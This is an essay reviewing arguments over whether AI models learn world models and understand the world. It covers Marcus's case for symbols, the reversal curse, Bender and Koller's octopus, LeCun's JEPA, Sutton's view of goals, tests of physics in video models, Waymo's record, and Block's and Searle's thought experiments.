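In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposes combining neural networks with symbols, a large store of general knowledge, methods of reasoning, and models of particular situations like the one in the table. He means the kind of symbols programmers already use. A variable such as x can stand for any number, so the rule y = x + 2 holds even for numbers nobody has tried.

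He illustrates the need for this with a small experiment from the 1990s. A simple layered network learned to copy binary numbers, but its training examples were all even, so they all ended in 0. It could copy new even numbers, but given 1111, it typically returned 1110. A person sees at once that the rule is to copy every digit, but in the network's training examples the last digit of the correct output was always 0. The usual training method also changes a connection in proportion to the signal coming through it. Since the last input was always 0, training never adjusted the connections leading out of it, whatever the network's size. Marcus found that adding layers or nodes made no difference.

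This is a real error that size cannot fix, but adding a few odd numbers to the training data would fix it, as would wiring the network differently. A network that applies the same parameters at every position, as convolution does, can apply what it learned from the other digits to the last one. The small network lacked the right inductive bias, the tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another. Explicit symbols are one way to provide it. Marcus thinks people have something of the kind from very early in life, because he and his colleagues found in 1999 that seven-month-old infants could recognise the pattern of "la ta ta" in new syllables.

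Stored knowledge and reasoning both let a system handle cases nobody has listed. A system that stores the fact that all humans are mortal does not need separate facts about Plato and Aristotle. Marcus's main example is Cyc, a program with a huge collection of hand-written common-sense facts, which drew subtle conclusions about who believed what in *Romeo and Juliet*. But its staff had first translated the plot into logic by hand, and Marcus admits that nobody knew how to derive such a model from a text automatically. This seems to be the proposal's biggest difficulty, because whatever translates the story must already understand much of it. If a neural network does the translation, its misreadings end up in the model, and the reasoning that follows will be valid but start from false premises.

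Hybrids work very well where the rules are exact. The leading chess program, Stockfish, uses a neural network to judge positions, while ordinary code generates the moves. There is less evidence that hybrids work on open-ended problems. Transformer reports that Unreasonable Labs, a start-up that combines language models with symbolic procedures, raised $13.5 million in March 2026. The company says its system proposed a butterfly-wing structure for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light. When the article's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

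### Rare cases

Marcus's more general argument against learning from examples is that the world contains too many kinds of situation. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation and each comes up once in 100,000 times. Together they make up a tenth of everything that happens. A learner that needs 100 examples of each kind must observe about ten million situations, or a hundred million if each kind is ten times rarer. Someone who knows that liquid escapes from broken bottles doesn't need to see every sort of bottle break. Steven Pinker, who finds Marcus and Davis convincing on this point, writes that enormous training sets at best compensate for the missing world model.

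Self-driving cars used to be the standard example. One of Marcus's columns for Communications of the ACM called such edge cases a serious problem, still unsolved "$100 billion later". According to an article in Transformer, Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation, whereas the article's writer passed a driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice. The cars have improved a great deal with experience, but they have needed far more of it than a person does.

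Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much data models that connect words with pictures need to improve. They tested 10 models that match images to captions and 24 that generate images, with training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. For each of 4,029 concepts, they counted the pairs in which the concept appeared in both the picture and the caption, and compared the count with how well the models handled that concept. Performance rose linearly as the number of examples grew exponentially, so if ten times as many examples add 10 points of accuracy, adding 30 points takes a thousand times as many. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images, and also when all the training pairs were synthetic.

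More than two thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the training data. Udandarao and colleagues therefore tested 40 image-matching models on the 290 rarest, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was narrowing as models grew.

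This is good evidence that covering the world by example takes a lot of data. It is weaker evidence about world models, since a person who has never heard of a wormsnake can't name one either. Marcus is more worried about how models handle familiar things in unfamiliar combinations, which counting concepts does not measure.

Later work suggests that language models often have more difficulty recalling facts than storing them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known if it could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, with rare facts only a few points behind popular ones. When models had to answer questions, that gap was often more than 25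 points. Larger models stored more but were not reliably better at recalling what they had stored. Letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answered recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts it had stored but could not recall directly.

### The reversal curse

A database that lists Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother can also be used to look up Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models do not store facts this way. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Thirty facts always gave the name first and another 30 always gave the description first, each in 30 different wordings. After training with the description first, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of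 the time. After training with the name first, it was right 50 percent of the time in the same order and never in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Performance in reverse did not improve with model size, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

The likely reason is next-token prediction. Training on "A is B" makes the network treat B as more probable after A, but making A more probable after B would not reduce the penalty. Berglund and colleagues offer this only as a sketch of an explanation.

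Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. Yet GPT-4 easily reverses the statement "A is B" when it is in the prompt. So the model can draw the inference, but does not apply it to facts it stored during training. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, though Berglund's team knows of no human case as extreme.

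*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines reversing a fact as swapping the names and replacing the relation with its inverse, so that "mother of" becomes "child of". Even huge training sets contain many facts in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few words are very common and most are very rare. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became far better at reversing facts.

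In 2026 *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* still listed the reversal curse as a representative weakness. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions about facts from Wikipedia than on direct ones, but picked the right answer from a multiple-choice list equally well for both. They conclude that the models have stored such facts but struggle to recall them in reverse. Writing out intermediate steps especially helped with reversed questions.

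In controlled experiments the failure is still almost total. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts using ordinary next-token training, and it again got close to 0 percent of reversals right. When they also trained it to restore hidden words, it got 45 percent right on invented celebrities. But the network still seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, rather than as a single record that works in both directions.

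Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the reversal curse arises because the network fails to represent a concept consistently across its different roles. They built a neural network that overcomes the curse without reversed training data, by predicting abstract representations instead of words. The curse supports Marcus's case against narrow scaling, since more parameters did not remove it in controlled tests. It does not support his case for explicit symbols, because the successful remedies changed how the networks learn without adding such symbols.

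### Replies, and what would count against the argument

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), Alexander first argued against inferring a permanent limit from present errors. He described a cycle in which critics find simple tasks that a new model fails, announce that these require true intelligence, and then have to find harder ones when a bigger model succeeds. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022) that he had never claimed to have *proved* anything. He argued that scaling had received a well-funded trial and that its failures were evidence that researchers should consider alternatives. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 percent and the chance that it will need symbols at 80 percent.

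The strength of this evidence depends on how often models fail, not on whether critics can still find failures. A critic who asks a thousand questions of a model that errs once in a hundred will find about ten mistakes, and more if he picks the questions well. So Marcus could easily have won his proposed bet on GPT-4 even if the model had a good but imperfect picture of the world.

Neural networks may also learn to carry out symbolic operations themselves. Marcus grants that someone could build a network that does this. If training produced one without anybody designing it, he could be right that intelligence needs symbols and still be wrong about scaling. GPT-4's success at reversing statements in its prompt is some evidence for this possibility, since a rule that works for arbitrary names is much like a rule with variables. In his 2025 essay, Marcus mentions work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart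 Russell and Jacob Steinhardt which suggests that language models faithfully represent small sets of simple propositions internally but do not always report them faithfully. He expects the internal representations to break down too as the propositions become more numerous and complex.

When others reply that people also fail such tests, Marcus says that human weaknesses are the wrong standard. People are bad at arithmetic, but he writes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that he has no interest in an AGI that can't do it. That is a sensible demand of a machine people will rely on, but it doesn't answer Alexander, who brought up the five-year-old to show that one can have a world model and still make mistakes.

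Marcus promised in 2022 to post a video admitting that he was wrong if "GPT-10" were just a bigger GPT-3, with nothing added, and could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and say when to laugh. Because it rules out additions, this is a test of narrow scaling. Developers have since added reinforcement learning and other tools, so a current model could do everything on the list without meeting his terms. He also said that he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system with a memory for symbolic statements. Such a success would support his view, even if most of the system were a very large neural network.

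## The case that understanding requires perception and action

Marcus objects to how neural networks store what they learn, while other critics object to what they learn from. A language model is trained on text about the world but neither sees the world nor acts in it. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no system can learn what words mean from words alone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text carries too little information about the world, so networks should learn mainly from video and other sensory data. Sutton thinks a system needs goals and must find out for itself what its actions do. A network trained on a million films would have the kind of data LeCun wants but would not meet Sutton's requirement, because nothing it did could change what happened in the films.

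### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller distinguish form, the marks or sounds that anyone can observe, from meaning, which links those forms to what a speaker wants to get across. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) gives their definition in symbols:

M ⊆ E × I

Meaning can be defined as a relation that pairs expressions with communicative intentions. Understanding an expression then means finding the intention that goes with it. Intentions usually concern things outside language, such as coconuts, but a language model's training data contains only expressions.

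Their thought experiment begins with two English speakers, A and B, who are alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A very accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

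The octopus can handle small talk. If A writes about a pretty sunset, it can produce the sort of thing B used to say about sunsets. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it worked. The octopus can't build the catapult because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it may still pass as B by congratulating A on a cool idea. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. To help, the octopus needs to know what bears and sticks are like, and according to Bender and Koller it fails.

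In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) takes the octopus to stand for a large language model with a shallow understanding that difficult enough questions would expose. The story therefore makes a prediction about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning, and the two need different evidence.

*On Degrees of Freedom* points out that the claim about meaning follows from the definition. If understanding is defined as linking expressions to intentions, a system that has only expressions cannot understand them, whatever it can do. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that critics of language models use "understanding" and "meaning" as if each word named one thing. The octopus plainly lacks grounding, but that doesn't settle whether it could have an accurate model of the islands, as a historian can of a battle nobody alive has seen. The historian has seen other things,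 though, while the octopus has seen nothing that A and B talk about.

The prediction about behaviour did badly. For example, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and found that it could not reliably finish the sum. They argued that no language model that learns from form alone could do so. OpenAI had already published results for GPT-3 when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, yet with a few worked examples in its prompt it got 100 percent of two-digit additions and about 80 percent of three-digit additions right.

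Arithmetic is well suited to learning from text because most of what there is to know about the number eight is how it relates to other numbers, and text contains those relations. A coconut also has physical properties, such as weight and texture, but people have described these in text too, and they have written about bears. The octopus had only two people's messages, whereas a language model trains on survival guides and physics textbooks. It can therefore give A sensible advice without having encountered a bear, so the bear emergency no longer distinguishes systems with grounding from systems without it.

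*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) treats the dispute mathematically. It considers a learner that sees only the expressions of a language but can check whether two of them have the same value in a given context. Programmers provide this kind of information when they write "assert x == 3". If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent without being told any of the values. If values depend on context, as when a variable stands for different numbers in different places, the task can become uncomputable, meaning that no amount of data or computation would be enough. English has many words whose reference depends on context, such as "it" and "there", but the theorem covers a whole class of languages and doesn't establish that the task is uncomputable for English in particular. Even if it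 were, a network could still get most sentences right without a method that works for all of them.

### Colour words and shared geometry

Colour is a good test of how much text captures of perception, because it seems like something one has to see. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how far apart colour terms lie inside text-only models with how different the colours look to people. The two corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

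In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a little grounding in the form of a few dozen examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes. They then tested it on colours not in the examples, and did the same with compass directions on a small grid. Because GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from web pages, they also rotated the whole space, which changes all the codes but keeps every relation between the items. The largest model could still fill in the missing items, but not when they scrambled the space at random. It seems to have learned how the colours are arranged relative to one another, so a few examples were enough to place the rest. If this holds more widely, a model trained only on text could learn to name many colours after seeing a few.

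In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on the same statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or from text. They tested this on about a thousand captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models. The highest overlap was about 0.16, or fewer than two pairs in ten on average, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left it open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement with a lot still to explain.

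Later tests have favoured a weaker version of the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores on some measures just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the pool from about a thousand items to millions, and the agreement fell sharply. Two models may agree on a small pool just because both put dogs near other dogs, but to agree on a pool of millions they also have to match on which particular dogs are closest to each other.

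*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) interprets such evidence more generously, as a sign that the statistics of text can encode "implicit grounding", and extends the argument to sound and brain signals. The evidence does show that text contains some trace of how the world looks, because people who can see wrote the captions and their descriptions preserve some of what they saw. But a coarse map of which things resemble each other is low on Mitchell's scale of world models, and it contains no information about what happens when one of those things falls off a table.

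### A child's eyes and a text corpus

LeCun's objection is about quantity. He compares the text a language model learns from with what reaches a child's brain through the eyes by the age of four. He has used different figures over the years, in the slides of LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, and in a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*:

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
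| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text in total | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 9 × 10^13 bytes |
| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Vision in total | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | 1.15 × 10^14 bytes |
| Vision divided by text | about 58 | about 1.3 |

The child's lead has almost vanished, mainly because LeCun now assumes a tenth as much data per nerve fibre as he did before. In the 2026 version, he argues that a four-year-old has taken in as much data in 16,000 hours as a person could read in 400,000 years. He concludes, as he did in the earlier version, that training on text alone will never produce anything like human intelligence.

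If the conclusion holds when the ratio changes nearly fiftyfold, it can't depend much on the ratio. Bytes measure how much data a channel can carry, not how much a learner can get out of it. A child who stares at a white wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who watches a carpenter. Lex Fridman raised a related objection in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He suggested that language is already highly compressed, so each byte of it may be worth many bytes of video. LeCun replied that language only approximately represents what people perceive, and that people use mental models that have little to do with words when they build something or imagine rotating an object. At ETH Zurich he added that the redundancy of video is an advantage. A network that learns by predicting one part of its data from another can learn nothing if the parts are unrelated.

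That is a good answer to the charge that video is repetitive, but it doesn't account for people blind from birth, who get none of this visual data and are about as intelligent as everyone else. Their case shows that 10^14 bytes of vision are unnecessary. It isn't an argument against perception in general, because they still hear, touch and move, and LeCun himself mentions touch. LeCun also told Fridman that an intelligence could be grounded in a simulated reality, so he isn't arguing that it needs a body.

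In his 2024 slides, LeCun separately argued that models which produce one token after another are "doomed". If each token has a probability e of introducing an error the answer can't recover from, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at one in a thousand, this is 37 percent for a thousand tokens and under 1 percent for five thousand. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can never repair an error. As Patel pointed out to Sutton, a model working on a maths problem will often write that its approach was wrong and start again. The slides also listed maths among the things language models are not good at. By June 2026, Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun was exempting maths and coding from his criticism, on the grounds that reasoning in these subjects consists of manipulating symbols. This distinction is reasonable, though he drew it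 after the models had improved.

### Predicting in an abstract space

LeCun doesn't think video can simply replace text. He spent about ten years training networks to predict the next frames of a video, pixel by pixel, and says he mostly failed. He explains why with the example of a pen held upright. When the hand lets go, anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction.

Suppose a pen is equally likely to fall left or right, and one pixel in the next video frame will be dark (1) if it falls left and light (0) if it falls right. If a network is trained to minimize the squared error of its guess g for that pixel, its average error is ½(1 − g)² + ½g², which is lowest at g = ½. The network therefore predicts grey, and the predicted frame contains two faint pens. A language model avoids this problem because it can give each token in a finite vocabulary its own probability.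 LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that nobody knows how to do that usefully for every possible video frame.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let x be the video so far, y what comes next and a an action, such as letting go of the pen. One part of the network, the encoder, turns x and y into lists of numbers, s_x and s_y, which are much shorter than the videos. A second part, the predictor, estimates s_y from s_x, the action and a variable z that stands for whatever x leaves open. Training reduces

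D( s_y, Pred(s_x, a, z) )

where D is a measure of distance. The network never has to reproduce y itself. The encoder can therefore learn to leave out the direction of the fall and the texture of the carpet, and keep the fact that the pen ends up on the floor. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking any of its molecules.

This training can fail if the encoder outputs the same numbers for every video, because the predictor is then always right even though the network has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. One remedy from his group, VICReg, adds a penalty when the numbers vary too little from one input to another, and another when different numbers carry the same information. Another remedy uses a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the prediction target. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that nobody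 completely understands why this one works.

A system can use a trained predictor to plan. It encodes what it sees, tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Engineers have controlled machines this way since the 1960s, but with models they wrote by hand. For long tasks, LeCun thinks a system must plan at several levels of detail. Someone going from New York to Paris first decides to go to the airport, then to find a taxi, then to walk to the lift, because they can't plan the whole journey as muscle movements. He calls planning at several levels an unsolved problem.

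Discarding unpredictable details is also risky, because some of them matter. A system that has bet on a coin toss can't predict the result, but it needs to register it. The training objective includes a term that rewards keeping information, and only experiments can show how well this balances against discarding what is unpredictable. The contrast with video generators is also weaker than it was. LeCun acknowledges that current generators usually predict in a compressed representation and then turn the result into pixels. He maintains that their job is easier, because they need to produce only one good-looking continuation and don't have to represent all the plausible ones.

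### Goals and correction

Sutton would not consider prediction enough for understanding if the system only watches. He told Patel that a world model predicts what will happen, while a language model predicts what a person would say. In his view, people have world models, but a network does not acquire one just by mimicking what they say.

Sutton supports this with an argument about truth. When an animal's expectation turns out to be wrong, it can learn from the surprise. A language model in a conversation gets no signal about which reply was right, because it has no goal that a reply could serve or fail to serve. Patel suggested that next-token prediction is a goal, but Sutton disagreed because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. Patel also pointed out that a model can give a sensible forecast of how a user will probably respond. Sutton granted that, but said the model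 would not change if the forecast proved wrong.

The last point is partly right. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so an unexpected reply affects only the rest of that conversation. During pretraining, however, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability is a correction for surprise, although it comes from text that somebody has already written. On his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel later described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long. In that respect pretraining resembles learning by acting, but the network's guess has no effect on the next word of the text, so the network doesn't learn what its own actions cause.

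Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does give a model a goal and lets it fail. Patel brought up the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that maths is different because a system can calculate the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. Programming falls somewhere in between. A model that runs its code and gets an error message has received outside correction, but a computer's responses are far more orderly than the physical world's.

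Sutton also denies that children learn by imitation. He says infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and that a person who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replies with the example of Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that no one could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepts the example but calls imitation a small addition to trial and error. But the hunters show that a learner can get knowledge from others that it would never have found by itself, and defenders of language models make the same claim about text. They also need to show that a system that starts from text can go on to learn from experience. Sutton concedes that this is possible in principle, but he expects it to fail because, in his experience, researchers who start from human knowledge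 become locked into it.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives some support to Sutton's emphasis on goals, since it shows that agents that can achieve long sequences of goals have a world model. But it applies however the agent became competent, so it doesn't favour learning from experience over learning from text.

### Whether video teaches physics

If lack of perception were the main problem, networks trained on video should have learned how objects move. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, using a simulated flat world where they knew the laws exactly and controlled what the training videos contained. Balls moved at constant speed, collided without losing energy or followed a parabola under gravity. The researchers trained video generators of different sizes on 30,000 to 3 million clips, gave them the first few frames of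 new clips and measured the speed of the balls in the generated frames.

More parameters and more training clips made the models' predictions nearly perfect for balls like those in training. The errors were about ten times as large for balls that were faster, slower, larger or smaller than any in training, and scaling up hardly reduced them. The models appeared to copy the most similar training clip, matching colour before size, speed or shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square.

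The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang's team also made scenes from eight kinds of object, using four kinds at a time. Training on 60 such combinations instead of 6 reduced the share of physically abnormal videos from 67 to 10 percent for combinations the model hadn't seen. This is encouraging for scaling, because most unfamiliar situations in ordinary life are new arrangements of familiar things. But the failure with speeds is the same kind of failure as that of Marcus's small network, which copied only even numbers. Seeing motion does not by itself teach a network that a ball keeps its speed, whatever that speed is. However, the models were small, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and clips of coloured shapes are a poor substitute for real footage.

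Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested video models against real footage in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* Their test, Physics-IQ, contains 396 eight-second videos of 66 scenes involving solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. They filmed each scene from three angles, in two takes. A model is given up to three seconds of a video and must generate the remaining five. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. A score of 100 means the generated video differs from the real one no more than the two takes differ from each other.

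The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. A realistic video is therefore weak evidence that a model understands physics. The scores may somewhat understate Sora's ability, because it had only a single frame to start from, and any model loses points for generating a plausible event that differs from the one filmed. Scores also rose quickly. In April 2025 the start-up Sand AI reported that its model MAGI-1 scored 56 when given the opening seconds and 30 when given only a still picture. Most of that difference is due to information about motion that a single frame doesn't contain.

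By 2026 companies were selling simulated worlds. Gamble describes Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates surroundings that a user can walk through in real time, and Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, which turns text, pictures or video into 3D scenes. These products come closer than film to what Sutton asks for, because a scene that a user can move around in must respond to actions. In his June 2026 talk, LeCun said the evidence was against the idea that models that produce "cute videos" understand the world. He runs a competing company, but the studies by Kang's and Motamed's teams also found evidence against such understanding in the models of their time.

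### Joint embedding models and robots

The best evidence for LeCun's alternative comes from a method developmental psychologists use with infants, which measures surprise at impossible events. If a toy car rolls off a platform and seems to float, a six-month-old barely reacts, while a ten-month-old stares. *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to V-JEPA, a joint embedding model from Meta. It compares the model's prediction error on pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and treats higher error as greater surprise. On the IntPhys test, V-JEPA's error was higher for the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could take video as input, scored close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

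This is a striking result for prediction in an abstract space, but IntPhys uses simple scenes. Meta's researchers released a harder version, IntPhys 2, in June 2025. Most models, including V-JEPA's successor, did little better than chance on it, while people got nearly all of it right. LeCun's claim in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events is therefore true only of some events in some settings.

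The successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, though at a much lower resolution. It still falls far short of a four-year-old's grasp of physical events, which is evidence against the idea that the amount of visual data matters most. Children also act on what they see, and evolution may have given them a head start.

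V-JEPA 2 did better at guiding a robot arm. Meta's team trained its predictor further on fewer than 62 hours of video of robots moving, then used it in two laboratories that had contributed none of the footage. The robot got a picture of the desired result, tested possible movements in the predictor, made the most promising one and looked again. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. V-JEPA 2.1, from March 2026, raised the success rate for grasping by another 20 percentage points. These tasks are modest, but the robot did them using a learned world model in LeCun's sense, trained on very little robot video.

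LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), AMI Labs says it will build models that ignore unpredictable detail in sensor data. The intended uses include industrial control, wearable devices, robotics and health care, according to Gamble. Tech Times also reported in June that preprints from LeCun's circle had found current models still brittle.

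Most robotics companies instead use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. LeCun has called these "doomed" because they need vast amounts of training data. Gamble explains that the best data come from people operating robots by remote control, so a company can collect only as much as its robots and operators have time for. Skills learned on one robot arm also transfer poorly to another. Yet in 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in, with some success. Its model, π0.5, had also learned from text and images on the web. The robot still made mistakes that a ten-year-old would not, but text and pictures made by people seem to be of some use even for physical tasks.

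### Learning to drive

LeCun's favourite example is driving. He says a teenager learns in about 20 hours, while car companies have millions of hours of recorded driving and still can't train a machine to drive as reliably by imitation. If they could, cars would drive themselves anywhere. He describes existing robotaxis as heavily engineered, with many extra sensors.

Later results count against this as a claim about performance. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo's cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. The cars were giving over half a million rides a week on city streets.

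Events that same month also gave LeCun some support. Several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most teenagers with 20 hours of practice would know that a police car parked across the lanes is there to stop traffic, even if they had never seen one there. On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused such rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

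A 17-year-old learning to drive would know what the closed road meant because they have already been awake for about 100,000 hours, and have spent them judging distances, avoiding obstacles and learning what the police do. The 20 hours of driving practice add to that. This fits LeCun's view that a general world model makes new skills quick to learn. But knowing what the police car is for comes more from living among people than from seeing, and much of that knowledge is in books. Waymo's cars also perceive and act. They have cameras, radar and laser sensors, and every mile they drive has consequences, but this was not enough to teach them what the closed road meant.

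## Whether having a world model amounts to understanding

Marcus, LeCun and the believers in scaling disagree about how a machine could acquire an accurate world model, but they mostly assume that a machine with a good enough one would understand the world. Several philosophers have doubted this. John Searle held that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program represents. Others think a system could predict everything that happens in some part of the world without grasping why. Some researchers think "understanding" covers several abilities, and that a network can have some of them without the others.

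### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that would pass without any intelligence. Its makers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour and keep those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It talks like a person for an hour, but the only intelligence involved is that of the people who compiled the list.

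Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them were intelligent. He is arguing against the first of the three senses of understanding, in which giving the right answers is enough. He does not object to world models, and his argument is a reason to look for them.

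*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in how it uses language, not in the process behind it. A more practical reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose a conversation runs to 1,000 tokens and each token has about 5.4 sensible continuations, the figure implied by the estimated loss of a perfect predictor. The list would need about 10^732 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any real system that responds sensibly to such a range of conversations must have condensed them somehow. Good behaviour over a wide enough range is therefore evidence of internal structure, even if Block is right that the two are different. But a network could still combine a little structure with many small look-up tables.

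In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish behaviour from structure by comparing two programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for certain times, while EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt². On an imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent right and EQUATION only 76, because the formula ignores air resistance. Anyone who equates understanding with test scores must prefer LOOK-UP, although only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. If the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Unfamiliar questions can therefore reveal a difference in structure that doesn't show up on familiar ones.

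### The man in the Chinese room

In 1980, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. The man identifies the characters by their shape and follows the book's instructions for which characters to pass back. The instructions are so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand language either, because it also handles symbols only by their shape.

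This argument is broader than Block's because the book can contain any program. The man might follow instructions to keep a record of where a wallet is at each moment of a story and where its owner believes it is. He could do this without a mistake and never learn that the story is about a wallet. If Searle is right, even an explicit and accurate world model of the kind Marcus asks for doesn't amount to understanding. Searle thought sensors wouldn't help either, because a camera's output would reach the man as more symbols. On this view, the man wouldn't understand even with the kind of connection to the world that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks. Searle thought understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack.

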